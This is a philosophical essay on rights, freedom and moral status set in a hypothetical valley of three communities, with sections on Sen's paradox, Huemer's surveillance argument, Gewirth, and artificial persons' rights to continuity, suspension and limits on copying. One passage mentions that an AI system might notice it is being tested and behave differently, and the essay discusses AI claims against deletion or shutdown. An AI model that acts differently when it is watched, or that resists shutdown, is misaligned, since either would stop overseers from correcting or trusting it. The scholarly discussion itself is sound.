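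Steiner assigns rights in advance to avoid comparing harms. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* likens his view to rights of way at a road junction. Drivers who had to stop at every crossing and explain the purpose of their journey would get home late. With a right-of-way rule, nobody has to ask whose journey matters more. This should appeal to a council that doesn't want to impose a standard of value.

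For the rule to work, two drivers must never both have the right of way. Steiner therefore requires rights to be compossible. According to a Cato Institute review of his book *An Essay on Rights*, this means that people can jointly perform all the actions the rights permit. Steiner thinks most contemporary theories of rights fail this test. Suppose the council gives the order a right to silence throughout the valley and the pleasure group a right to hold concerts. At the first concert, the council has a duty to stop the music and a duty to protect the musicians, and it cannot perform both.

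Property rights can pass the test. If every place and object has exactly one owner at any given time, and only the owner may decide what happens to it, the owners' rights do not overlap. The pleasure group decides what happens in its orchards, and the monks decide what happens in their woods. But music drifts across boundaries, so the council still has to decide whether owning the woods includes a right to keep sound out. If it does, the pleasure group must play quietly near the boundary. Otherwise, the monks must put up with the noise. Both rules are compossible, so the council cannot use Steiner's test to choose between them.

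Steiner held that rights are compossible if and only if the actions they protect have no physical part in common. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019) argues that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, because actions can overlap physically without making each other impossible. For example, the monks might have a right to ring the valley's bell at noon as a call to prayer, and the scholars a right to ring it then to set their clocks. One joint pull of the rope would serve both purposes. If this is correct, the communities can share more than a strict division of property suggests.

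The test may also remove rights that people badly need. If a hungry villager has a right to food and the only grain belongs to a grower who has a right to keep it, one of these rights must be dropped or narrowed. Critics believe that any set of rights worth having will contain such conflicts. Steiner could answer that a right is little use to the villager if someone else has an equally good right to refuse her. That is a reason to decide between the villager and the grower, but not a reason to favor either one.

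### Who owns what to begin with?

The valley's 90 units of land can be divided in many ways that let each group use its share without preventing the others from using theirs. Suppose the pleasure group has 120 members, the scholars 40 and the monks 20, and the monks arrived first and claimed 70 units.

| How the council divides the land | Pleasure group | Order | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among communities | 30 | 30 | 30 |
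| Equally among persons | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| By first arrival, with the rest shared equally | 10 | 70 | 10 |

Under each division, all three communities can exercise their rights without conflict. But if what a community achieves is proportional to its land, the order achieves seven times as much by its own standard under the last division as it does under equal shares. The council therefore influences how far each standard is realised, even if it never comments on prayer or pleasure. It can't avoid this influence by choosing the division that produces the most value, because adding up pleasure, contemplation and knowledge would require a common scale.

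Steiner adds a premise of equality to settle the question. He holds that people own themselves and have equal claims to natural resources, a position known as left-libertarianism. This favours giving equal shares to persons rather than to communities, so the monks would lose most of their woods. They might reasonably ask why a community's way of life should shrink because it attracts few members.

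In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick judges a distribution by its history. He argues that people are entitled to unowned things they justly acquired and to things justly transferred to them by someone entitled to them. A principle of rectification covers past injustices such as theft. He objects to patterned principles, which distribute goods according to some feature such as need or merit, because people's gifts and exchanges would keep upsetting the pattern and institutions would have to interfere repeatedly to restore it.

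The monks' claim to 70 units then depends on whether arriving first was a just way to acquire them, and Nozick does not give a complete principle of acquisition. He accepts that rewarding people according to how much they benefit others who can pay would seem arbitrary unless the initial holdings were acceptable or later exchanges removed their effects. Exchange may remove those effects where fortunes rise and fall quickly, but an order that never sells its woods could keep its advantage for centuries. The communities may also bargain over land, but each has to bargain with what it already holds.

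### Sen's prude and lewd

Even where everyone agrees about who may decide what, respecting people's choices can lead to a result that nobody wants. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that individual rights can conflict with the weak Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank the first higher.

Sen's example has two people, whom we can call Prude and Lewd, and one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it (*p*), Lewd reads it (*l*) or nobody does (*o*). Their preferences are:

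| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | *o* | *p* | *l* |
| Lewd | *p* | *l* | *o* |

Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it than have Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather have Prude read it and be embarrassed. Suppose each has the right to decide whether to read it, and write *x* ≻ *y* when society should rank *x* above *y*.

1. If Prude is not reading the book, the choice between *l* and *o* belongs to Lewd. Lewd prefers *l*, so *l* ≻ *o*.
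2. If Lewd is not reading it, the choice between *o* and *p* belongs to Prude. Prude prefers *o*, so *o* ≻ *p*.
3. Both of them prefer *p* to *l*, so by the Pareto principle *p* ≻ *l*.

Together these give *p* ≻ *l* ≻ *o* ≻ *p*, a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, another ranks above it. If Lewd reads the book, both would have preferred Prude to read it. If nobody reads it, society has overruled Lewd about Lewd's own reading, and if Prude has to read it, society has overruled Prude. Sen showed that no rule can handle every possible combination of preferences, satisfy the Pareto principle, and give at least two people a protected choice of this kind. He concluded that society should sometimes set the Pareto principle aside.

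The cycle arises because Prude and Lewd care about what the other reads. If each cared only about their own reading, Prude would have no reason to prefer *p* to *l*, so the two would not be unanimous.

### Value standards that concern what others do

Many value standards concern other people's conduct. The monks may pray for every soul in the valley, and the scholars may want rare plants to survive on everyone's land. If there were only one ticket to the baths, a devout monk and a mischievous bather could have the same preferences as Prude and Lewd.

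The promise of freedom to develop value by their own standard is ambiguous for agents like these. The council can leave the monks free to pray and preach, but it can't guarantee that the valley becomes pious without taking away the bathers' freedom. A hermit who cares only about his own soul may get everything he values from a hut and a locked door, while a missionary with the same hut and rights gets very little of what he values. Equal freedom therefore serves inward-looking standards better than outward-looking ones, so the missionary won't think it neutral, though it may still be the right policy.

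Other accounts of freedom and rights face similar problems. Republican philosophers hold that a person is free when nobody has arbitrary power over them. List (2004) argues in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* that this kind of freedom has much the same formal structure as Sen's and faces a version of his paradox. Chung (2018) extends Sen's framework in *The Impossibility of Liberal Rights in a Diverse World* to people who perceive the same outcome differently. His formal results suggest that as their perspectives diverge, it can quickly become impossible to make social choices that respect everyone's rights. For example, Lewd considers reading in bed a private act, but a monk who believes that God punishes the whole valley for one person's sin may think no act is private.

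### Letting the parties make a contract

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard argued that Sen's rights are too rigid, because their holders cannot give them up. If Prude and Lewd both want Prude to read the book, they can make a contract in which Prude agrees to read it and Lewd agrees not to. Both prefer this outcome to *l*. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought Sen "transparently wrong" to call this result illiberal, since the right to make contracts is among the most important liberal rights.

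Sen objected that Lewd could not make sure that Prude read the book. Chang answers that this is a practical difficulty, which does not show that the trade would be bad if it took place. But the valley's council has to deal with practical difficulties. To enforce the contract, it would have to send someone to watch Prude read. If it did not enforce the contract, Lewd might give up the book for nothing.

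Sen also suggested that two people who believe in minding their own business might refuse to trade, even though trading would make both happier. Chang replies that someone who refuses on principle does not prefer the trade all things considered, so there is no unanimous preference to override. Chang's reply seems right for the maximal freedom policy, because the policy lets agents judge by their own standards, and Lewd may value minding his own business more than his own happiness.

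Gibbard's formal version of the idea is more vulnerable because it gives people a reason to lie. It cancels rights based on the preferences people report, rather than on contracts they sign. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, uses Gibbard's marriage example. Edwin would most like to stay single, but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. If both are honest, Edwin exercises his right to stay single and nobody marries.

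Suppose Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single. Using his right to refuse her would now lead to the outcome Edwin likes least, so the rule treats him as having waived it, and he marries her. Edwin could bluff in return by claiming that he would rather she married the judge than him. If neither backs down, Angelina marries the judge, which is the outcome they both like least. Karni doubts that a result that depends on threats, counter-threats and cheating can be called just. He also proves that removing an option nobody chose can change the result. If Angelina really would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin marries her while the judge is available, but stays single if the judge leaves town.

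A council that only enforces voluntary contracts would not need to ask people for their preferences. People can still bluff when they bargain, but Edwin would keep his right until he agreed to give it up.

### Rights as limits on what society may choose

Nozick thinks the trouble comes from treating a right as the power to decide how society ranks two outcomes. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he proposes that people exercise their rights first, and society then chooses among the options that remain. If he has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and picks Massachusetts, society can no longer choose outcomes in which he lives in New York. In Sen's example, Prude decides not to read the book, which eliminates *p*. Lewd decides to read it, which eliminates *o*. Only *l* is left, so society has nothing to rank and no cycle arises.

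Both of them would still have preferred *p*. Nozick's account permits this outcome, but it also allows them to make Gibbard's contract. A follower of Mill might apply the Pareto principle only when choosing a general code of rights, and then accept whatever people do within it. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue instead that any principle of fairness, including respect for liberal rights, would sometimes make everyone worse off, and that policy should therefore give such principles no weight. This would settle Sen's example, but it would also let the preferences of enough offended neighbours outweigh a reader's.

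Nozick's solution suits a council that refuses to rank ways of life, because the council never has to judge which outcome is better. A council that *maximises* freedom cannot adopt this solution, because it would have to overrule Prude or Lewd whenever doing so increased total freedom.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

Someone who keeps a dangerous device at home has not yet harmed anybody, so it is unclear whether the harm principle allows the council to intervene. The usual solution is to weigh the likely damage against the loss of freedom. Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, argues that this weighing could eventually justify restricting freedom almost everywhere. He had not previously thought there were any very strong arguments against libertarianism, and he asked his readers for a good reply to this one.

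1. As technology advances, people can do more with it at less cost, and they can turn almost any technology to harmful purposes.
2. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy humanity cheaply and easily.
3. People are so varied that, among billions, at least one will want to do it.
4. Bans on particular technologies will not be enough, because nobody can foresee every threat. Defences will not be enough either, because destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them.
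5. Institutions may therefore have to monitor everyone at all times, including government officials.

The third step can hold even if each person is very unlikely to use such a technology. If each of 8 billion people had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of using it in a given year, the chance that nobody did would be about *e*^−8, or 0.03%.

The stakes are also enormous. Huemer supposes that humanity could last another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and an average lifespan of 80 years. That makes 8 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives.

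Supporters of the maximal freedom policy cannot dismiss this argument as an appeal to some other value, such as order, because extinction would end everyone's freedom. A council that restricts freedom only for the sake of freedom could therefore have a reason to watch every household. That reason is strongest if the council also counts the freedom of people who do not yet exist.

Several of Huemer's readers replied that monitoring everyone is out of proportion to the danger. One suggested a state that strictly controls dangerous technologies but is otherwise liberal. Another proposed monitoring machines instead of people, but Huemer expects that someone would disable the software. A third argued that a technology able to destroy humanity would probably first cause some lesser disaster, such as the collapse of the internet, and that we should wait for such evidence before giving up so much.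 Waiting would let the council's powers grow with the evidence, but it is risky if extinction could soon follow a lesser disaster. Huemer also thinks a threat may look improbable until it is too late to stop.

A reader called Yujiri pointed out that future people would also have to live under the tyranny. If it made their lives half as good, the loss across 100 trillion lives would equal the value of 50 trillion lives. Whether this defeats the argument depends on how dangerous freedom is. Suppose constant monitoring gives humanity a 90% chance of a long future, but at half the quality. Its expected value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, where 1 is the value of a guaranteed long and free future. A free society with an 80% chance of lasting would have an expected value of 0.8, so freedom would be better. If its chance were only 10%, its expected value would be 0.1 and monitoring would be better. Huemer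 believes that a free society would have almost no chance once anyone could destroy the world. People who think such a technology is unlikely, or that good defences against it are possible, will put different chances into the calculation and reach a different answer.

The state itself may be the greater danger. Another reader noted that states have historically been the best means for a small group to ruin whole peoples and classes. Huemer accepts that governments create existential risks, but argues that humanity would survive much longer if only the largest governments had the technology than if every individual did, because very few people want to destroy everything and a large group is unlikely to agree to it. His argument is persuasive about deliberate extinction but less reassuring about other disasters. A government that watched everyone could prevent any opposition from forming and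 rule for centuries without killing more than a few people. Agents would survive, but they would be free to develop value only by the government's standard.

Yujiri later suggested that people might give up privacy without giving up the power to act. In principle, a council could watch the monks, the bathers and the scholars all day and intervene only when someone tried to commit mass murder. Since nobody would stop them from praying, bathing or reading, they would lose little negative freedom. Republicans would object that the watchers could start interfering whenever they liked. Huemer's proposal to monitor officials as well would help only if the monitors were independent and could stop the officials.

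## Who may claim this freedom, and does it include a right to continue existing?

The maximal freedom policy grants freedom to all agents, so the council has to know who the agents are. The valley's adults are easy cases. The harder cases are its children, its dogs, the people who will live there a century from now, and any artificial agents someone may build.

### Three tests for having a claim

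The most familiar test is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth used the ability to act for purposes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he counted behaviour as action only if the agent controls it by unforced choice and aims at something it considers worth achieving. Rawls's test was the possession of two moral powers, a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good.

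| | Sentience | Acting for purposes | The two moral powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant | Yes | Not yet | Has the potential |
| Dog | Yes | In a simple way | No |
| Person born a century from now | In future | In future | In future |
| Present AI systems | Disputed | In a limited way | Probably not |
| Possible artificial person | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |

Rawls's test includes infants because it requires only the capacity for the two powers, which a child can develop. Gewirth also included people who will probably act for purposes later. But Rawls postponed the case of people with severe intellectual disabilities, who may never develop either power, and critics such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum found his treatment inadequate. A test based on sentience would include these people.

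Beyleveld (2011) defends Gewirth in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, and requires an agent to be able to ask what it may do. A dog that chases a ball seems to have a purpose, but it cannot ask that question. Rawls also placed animals outside the scope of justice, though he thought people have duties of compassion and humanity towards them. Christine Korsgaard disagrees and argues that we should treat all sentient animals as ends in themselves.

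The council can forbid cruelty to dogs without giving them the freedom the policy describes. That freedom is for developing value by one's own standard, and dogs have wants but apparently no standard for judging them. The closest match to what the policy needs is therefore the ability to act for purposes, together with the ability to judge which purposes are worthwhile. Requiring Rawls's sense of justice as well looks too demanding. A man who cannot care about justice may still have a standard of value, and the council can restrain him when he threatens others while still accepting his claim to live by that standard when he doesn't.

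The council takes sides whichever test it chooses. The pleasure group will see no point in freedom for a being that feels nothing, while the order may ask whether the being has a soul. The council cannot avoid the choice by appealing to public justification, because it would first have to know whose objections count.

### People who do not exist yet

If the council lets the pleasure group exhaust the soil, people in a century will be less free because they will have fewer ways to live there. Schmidt (2023) argues in *The Freedom of Future People* that the usual liberal reasons for valuing present freedom are also reasons for valuing future freedom. He cites a 2021 decision in which the German Constitutional Court overturned a climate bill. The court held that the bill left too much of the emissions cuts for later and so failed to protect freedom over time.

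Schmidt distinguishes promoting freedom from respecting it. We have reason to promote freedom because it makes lives better and helps societies progress, and to respect it because people set their own ends. He assumes that respect requires us to secure a sufficient level of freedom for every person, including those not yet born. Respect also gives us a reason not to create people who would have very little freedom, but no reason to create people who would have a lot.

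Suppose the council could build houses for 100 more people, all of whom would be free. If it wants to promote freedom, it has a reason to build the houses, since more free people means more freedom. But if it leaves the land empty, it doesn't fail to respect anyone, because the 100 people never exist. Future people can therefore have a claim to be free once they exist, even if they have no claim to be created. Likewise, a right to *continue* existing begins only once someone exists to hold it.

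A council that only promotes freedom might demand a great deal of people alive today, because future people could vastly outnumber them, as in Huemer's argument. Schmidt expects a milder conflict, because policies that are good for freedom in the long run usually preserve it in the short run too. He accepts that some present restrictions, such as those that limit climate change, would still be justified.

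### Artificial persons

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) argues that an AI system could have both of Rawls's moral powers without being sentient. It begins with the sense of justice, which involves understanding principles and applying them to cases. These are intellectual tasks, and neither obviously requires feeling. But Rawls also wanted citizens to act *from* the principles, and it may seem that only a being with an inner life can do that.

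Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that the motive mattered to Rawls because he worried about opportunists, who keep to fair terms while it suits them and defect when they gain the upper hand. Sincere citizens would keep to those terms even then. The two differ in what they would do as circumstances change, so a system that felt nothing could be as steadfast as a sincere citizen. Researchers could test for this steadfastness by simulating elections in which the system is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. The test would not be conclusive, since a sophisticated system might notice it was being tested and behave differently.

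An AI system might have the capacity for a conception of the good even if it has no feelings. Someone might object that nothing can go well or badly for a being without feelings, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that this assumes a particular theory of well-being. Other theories count achievement, knowledge or the satisfaction of desires. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar imagine an artist who cares only about the work and not at all about being happy. Rawls would say that this artist has a conception of the good, and an AI system might have a similar one.

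They also think that adding a sentience requirement would be illiberal. Sentience seems to come in degrees. If any amount were enough, the faintest feeling would decide whether a being was a person. If status rose with the amount, a human who hardly feels pleasure would rank below the rest of us. This is a good argument against basing a being's status on how much it feels.

Leaving sentience out is less clearly neutral. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar say that human dignity rests on our higher faculties and not on "the qualities we share with shrimp", and the pleasure group would reject that ranking. A member of that group who had to share the orchards with an unfeeling system could complain that the land was going to something that could not benefit from it. Rawls's conception of the person gives a reason to dismiss the complaint, but only to people who accept that conception.

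According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, present AI systems lack the two powers. These systems reason well about ethics but behave inconsistently, and they cannot yet pursue a conception of the good over a span comparable to a human life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that future systems will acquire the powers spontaneously, and expect that someone would have to design a system to have them.

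If someone did, the system would have the same standing as a human being but different claims. It would need electricity and repairs instead of food and medicine. It might split into a thousand copies, merge them again, or restart from a backup, and it is hard to say how many votes it should then have. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore reject simply giving artificial persons the existing list of human rights. They leave open whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution. So the valley's council cannot give all agents equal freedom by giving each the same set of permissions.

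### Gewirth's argument

An agent must exist to develop value, but this does not show that anyone has a duty to let it exist. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth tried to derive such a duty from what every agent must accept about itself.

1. I act for purposes that I consider good, by whatever standard I use.
2. I cannot succeed in my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
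3. Other people therefore ought not to interfere with my having them.
4. This amounts to claiming a right to them.
5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that all agents have the right.

"Good" in the first step means only "worth achieving". A burglar considers a burglary good in this sense, so the argument is supposed to apply to him as much as to a monk. This should appeal to a council that doesn't want to impose a value standard.

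Gewirth divides well-being into three levels. The basic level includes life, health, food and shelter. The next covers what an agent needs to keep its abilities undiminished, such as not being robbed or lied to, and the highest covers what expands those abilities, such as education, self-esteem and income. Existence is therefore among the most important things agents have a right to, but it is only one of many. A monk who has taken a vow of poverty may doubt that income is one of them, but he can hardly deny that life is, because he has to be alive to pray.

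A monk might still ask why he should claim what agents in general need, rather than only what monks need. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) answers that prudence requires agents to identify with the role of an agent as such. This is plausible for someone who may change their plans, but someone who would rather die than stop being a monk has less reason to identify with the role of an agent.

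### Does needing something give anyone a right to it?

Critics mostly accept that agents need freedom and well-being, but doubt that this gives them a right to either. Suppose a drought leaves a well with only enough water for one household, but two need it to survive. Each can think "we must have this water" and also admit that the other has no duty to leave it to them. The households will compete for the water, but neither seems to contradict itself.

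Martin Golding made a related objection on behalf of the prudent amoralist, someone who looks after his own interests and has no use for the concept of a right. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, replied that such a person cannot consistently deny having rights. In outline, his proof runs:

1. I must have freedom and well-being.
2. Suppose I deny that I have a right to them.
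3. Then I must deny that other people ought to refrain from interfering with them.
4. So I must accept that other people may interfere.
5. So I must accept that I may be without freedom and well-being, which contradicts the first step.

Gewirth called this right *prudential*, because the agent claims it for his own purposes. He thought the amoralist could not avoid the language of rights. If the amoralist can save his life only by doing a certain thing, he must accept that he ought to do it, that he ought therefore to be free to do it, and so that other people ought not to stop him. Golding also suggested that amoralists could speak of rights only after agreeing to cooperate on certain rules. Gewirth answered that slaves have claimed rights against masters with whom they had no such agreement.

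The example of slavery shows that people can claim rights without any agreement, but not that the amoralist has to claim them. In the drought, "I ought to get the water" gives me a reason to act, but it gives my neighbour a reason to hold back only if she cares whether I survive. If a prudential right merely expresses what I need from her, I can accept that she has the same right and still try to beat her to the well. If it also gives her a duty, Gewirth has to explain where that duty comes from.

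Beyleveld offers a newer reply, using two agents called Albert and Brenda. If Albert decided to treat Brenda's need for the conditions of agency exactly as he treats his own, he would have to grant that she has a right to those conditions. But he would only be applying to her need the attitude he already had towards his own. Beyleveld concludes that Albert's attitude towards his own need must already have amounted to claiming a right.

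A critic can answer that the attitude binds only Albert. Before he becomes impartial, he thinks he ought to protect his own agency, and afterwards he thinks he ought to protect Brenda's too. Both duties fall on him, so the comparison does not show that he must believe Brenda has a duty to protect *his* agency.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) represents Gewirth's argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and checks each step. *Safety without alignment* (2023) reports that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller completed a formal version, and infers that anyone who accepts the argument must think Gewirth's principle binds artificial general intelligence as well as humans. The formal proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises as written, but Golding could still reject those premises, including their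 assumptions about the words "ought" and "right".

The maximal freedom policy does not need the disputed step. The first stage of the argument holds that agents must value the conditions of their own agency. Beyleveld also argues that anyone who accepts this stage, and is already committed to treating all agents impartially, must grant everyone rights to those conditions. A council that promises freedom to *all* agents has made roughly that commitment to impartiality. It therefore has a good reason to protect each agent's existence, though this reason would not persuade an egoist.

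### Not destroying an agent and keeping it going

A right against destruction forbids others to kill or delete an agent, while a right to upkeep requires somebody to supply what the agent needs to keep existing, such as food or electricity. If the pleasure group burns down the monastery with the monks inside, it violates the right against destruction. If the monks' crops fail and nobody sends them grain, this violates only a right to upkeep.

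Gewirth accepted both rights, but held that the right to help applies only when agents cannot secure what they need by their own efforts and others can help without a comparable loss. Someone who can save a drowning child by ruining their clothes must do so. When rights conflict, Gewirth gave priority to the one that protects what is more necessary for action. Life is more necessary than property, so the council may tax the pleasure group to feed the monks through a bad winter, though Nozick would not allow this tax.

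In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) propose that artificial persons would have a right to continuity of existence. This right would protect them from permanent deletion and let them keep a persistent state and a single identity. Alexander and Simon mention that it might also include access to energy, as human rights include food and water, but they do not endorse including it.

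The right against destruction matters even where upkeep is plentiful. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that the owner of a computer could delete an "obsolete" digital mind and immediately run a newer one on the same hardware. If this happened often, there could be huge numbers of short lives. Each replacement would leave the number of agents unchanged, and if the newer minds had more options, total freedom would rise, so a council that only maximises total freedom would have to approve. If each agent has a right against destruction, the gain to the newcomer does not justify deleting the agent it replaces.

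### Why a right to upkeep requires limits on copying

Suppose the valley has 100 units of upkeep per period, and each artificial agent needs one unit to keep running. There are ten agents at first, and each makes one copy of itself every period.

| Doublings | Agents | Units available per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.625 |

After four doublings the agents need 160 units, but there are only 100. If the council divides the units equally, nobody has enough to run. If it gives one unit each to 100 agents, the other 60 get nothing. Doubling the supply to 200 units would solve the problem for one period, and then there would be 320 agents.

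All 160 agents can have a right against destruction, since they can all refrain from deleting one another. But they cannot all have a right to one unit of upkeep, because 100 units cannot meet all those claims at once. Under Gewirth's limit on the duty to help, an agent with only one unit need not give it away, since it would die in the other's place. The holders of the 100 units may therefore keep them, but the council cannot use this limit to decide who should have received them.

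The council could favour the ten originals and their earliest copies, but a principle suggested by Shulman and Bostrom counts against this. Under it, two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways. A copy did not choose to be made, and it may have the same memories and plans as the original. So if the council wants to guarantee upkeep to every agent, it has to limit copying before the shortage arises.

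Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on reproduction by imagining that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Any welfare system would soon go bankrupt unless the law restricted the machine's use. Parents might have to post a bond that covered the child's needs, or the state might issue a fixed number of permits. The limits would then apply to digital minds because they can copy themselves quickly, not because they are digital.

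A bond suits the valley's council better than a quota, because the council doesn't have to judge whose copies are worth making. Suppose each of the ten original agents owns ten units of upkeep per period. An agent that must endow each copy with one unit can make nine copies and keep one unit for itself. The population then stops at 100, and everyone has enough. The rule still favours agents that own more at the start, and it most restricts any agent that values having as many copies of itself as possible.

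Without limits on reproduction, humans could be among the first to lose their upkeep. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income for both humans and digital minds. As the digital population grew, equal payments would fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which could be far less than a human needs. Dividing the money according to benefit would be no better for humans, because the same sum might support a digital mind for a year or a human for a day. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that a universal safety net would require limits on reproduction in the short run, whereas the problem would take very long to arise if only humans reproduced.

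Copying can also overwhelm elections, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that creators might have to share their own vote with their copies. Illegal copies are a harder problem, because deleting one would punish it for something its maker did. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might limit such a copy's political power, so that nobody gains by making one.

### Agents who do not want to survive

Some value standards give survival no weight. A monk may believe that death brings him closer to God. A scholar may care only that a rare orchid outlives her, and would give up her medicine to pay for its protection. She has to be alive to work for the orchid, but it can flourish after her death. So an agent's own standard may sometimes value its existence less than something else the council could give it.

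Letting agents give up the right deals with most of these cases. Beyleveld holds that agents do not contradict themselves by damaging or even ending their own agency, as long as they understand and accept what they are losing. Since Albert's rights are subject to his will, he can release Brenda from her duty to help him. But she may not take his silence as a refusal. If he can answer, she should ask, and if he is unconscious, she should help him unless he has already objected.

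If the monk stops eating, a council that maximises total freedom has a reason to feed him by force, because by dying he would lose all his later options. The council can let him decide only if it treats his existence as something he has a right to, rather than as a quantity of freedom to preserve.

Consent is less convincing when someone has designed the agent to give it. A company might build artificial agents that do not mind deletion, and then delete them whenever convenient. Bostrom and Shulman warn that even informed consent may fail to protect an AI system's interests if its makers engineered that consent. Alexander and Simon cite proposals to give AI systems the goal of being turned off, along with Eric Schwitzgebel's reply that designing persons to value their lives lightly "arguably makes things worse, not better".

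But upbringing shapes human standards too, so the council cannot dismiss every standard that somebody else has influenced. It could ask whether the agent can reconsider its standards, as Rawls's second moral power requires. A monk who has weighed other ways of life and still refuses food meets this condition, but a system built so that it can never question deletion does not. The council would then be relying on autonomy as well as non-interference.

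### Suspension and deletion

Alexander and Simon base their account of AI rights on the difference between suspending an artificial agent and deleting it. Suspension stops the agent from running but preserves all the information it needs to resume, while deletion destroys that information. It includes the system's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training, and its current state. As long as both are preserved, they argue, a suspended agent still exists and has lost only its liberty, much as a person does in quarantine. The law restricts liberty far more readily than it restricts the right to life.

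Suspension is a serious loss of freedom even when it does not threaten an agent's existence. A suspended system does not age or suffer, but the world changes without it. A scholar system suspended for fifty years may wake to find that its collaborators have died and someone has ploughed up the meadow it was studying. The claim that a suspended agent gives up no future opportunities therefore goes too far.

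Suspending agents could make the shortage of upkeep less deadly. The council could let the 160 agents take turns, with 100 running at any time. Ignoring the cost of storage, each would run 62.5% of the time, and that share would halve each time the number of agents doubled. Storage also costs money, so the council would still have to limit copying eventually.

Alexander and Simon are mainly concerned with danger. Some prominent AI researchers oppose rights for AI systems because they might prevent people from shutting down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that courts already balance one person's rights against another's, and generally require the least restrictive measure that will protect the public. Deleting a system that might do harm in future could fail this requirement. Suspending it would usually meet the requirement and keep people safe.

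Gewirth's principles give a similar result. He allowed interference with agents who violate or threaten the rights of others, but only as much as needed to protect those rights. If suspension stops the threat, deletion is excessive. Nobody knows how to suspend a human safely, so the council would have to imprison a dangerous human, who would keep aging.

Nozick left open whether rights give way in a catastrophe, but Gewirth thought some rights never do. He imagined terrorists who would attack a city with nuclear weapons unless a man called Abrams tortured his mother to death. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse, and that the terrorists alone would be responsible for the deaths that followed, because they would choose to cause them. This is hard to accept when there are very many victims, since Abrams could foresee their deaths and prevent them.

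Alexander and Simon sketch a procedure for suspending artificial persons, modelled on quarantine and the commitment of dangerous psychiatric patients. A trusted AI system that is not itself a person would watch for signs of danger and could suspend an artificial person at once. A board of humans and artificial persons would then review the case. Since the suspended agent could not speak for itself, a representative chosen in advance would argue on its behalf, and the decision could be appealed.

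Alexander and Simon write about United States law and future systems, and do not think present systems qualify as persons. Their criteria include reasoning, autonomy, a lasting identity and perhaps sentience, along with a reliable disposition to act morally and keep promises. A system that could never become trustworthy would probably not qualify, so no such right would prevent its deletion. The maximal freedom policy makes no such exception, because a hostile agent also has a value standard. To delete one, the council would need to show that no milder measure would protect everyone else.

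The reviews have to offer a real prospect of release. Alexander and Simon accept that permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion. If the council stored a troublesome system and never considered restarting it, the system would never again pursue anything it valued, even if its data survived for centuries.

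## May communities restrict the freedom of their own members?

The maximal freedom policy protects groups as well as individuals, and restricting its members may be part of how a group lives by its value standard. Suppose families have settled with the contemplative order, and the elders forbid music, travel and books from the scholars' library. The adults accepted these rules when they joined, but Ruth, who is fourteen and was born there, never did. The elders' rules make Ruth less free to develop a standard of her own, but if the council overrules the elders, the order becomes less free to live by its standard.

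Weinstock distinguishes two kinds of liberals who would disagree about Ruth. Toleration liberals see autonomy as one value among others and think people can live well without choosing their way of life. They tend to see no wrong for the state to correct as long as members can leave. Autonomy liberals accept that a life of obedience can be good, but only if the person chose it under fair conditions. They are more willing to help members whom a group disadvantages, such as women with few opportunities for education or work.

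### Is a right to leave enough?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks a community may govern its members strictly as long as it does not stop them from leaving. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares a free society to a group of islands, each with its own rules and none with authority over the rest. People may associate on any terms they accept. He thinks a community has authority because its members go along with it, which they show by staying. He does not believe that groups have rights of their own.

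Kukathas also holds that a person can be free to leave even when they would lose a great deal by leaving. If a rich patron offers a monk a fortune to stay in the monastery, the monk would give up more by leaving than before, but he is no less free to go. Kukathas has negative freedom in mind.

Kukathas accepts that his view would tolerate communities that leave children illiterate, arrange marriages and refuse conventional medicine. He thinks it is more dangerous to give one authority the power to correct them all. Australian history shows that this danger is real. For much of the twentieth century, officials took Aboriginal children from their families, often believing this would improve the children's prospects.

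But staying is poor evidence that someone accepts a community's rules. Ruth cannot leave by herself at fourteen. At twenty she may stay because she is content or because she knows of nowhere to go, and an outsider could not tell which.

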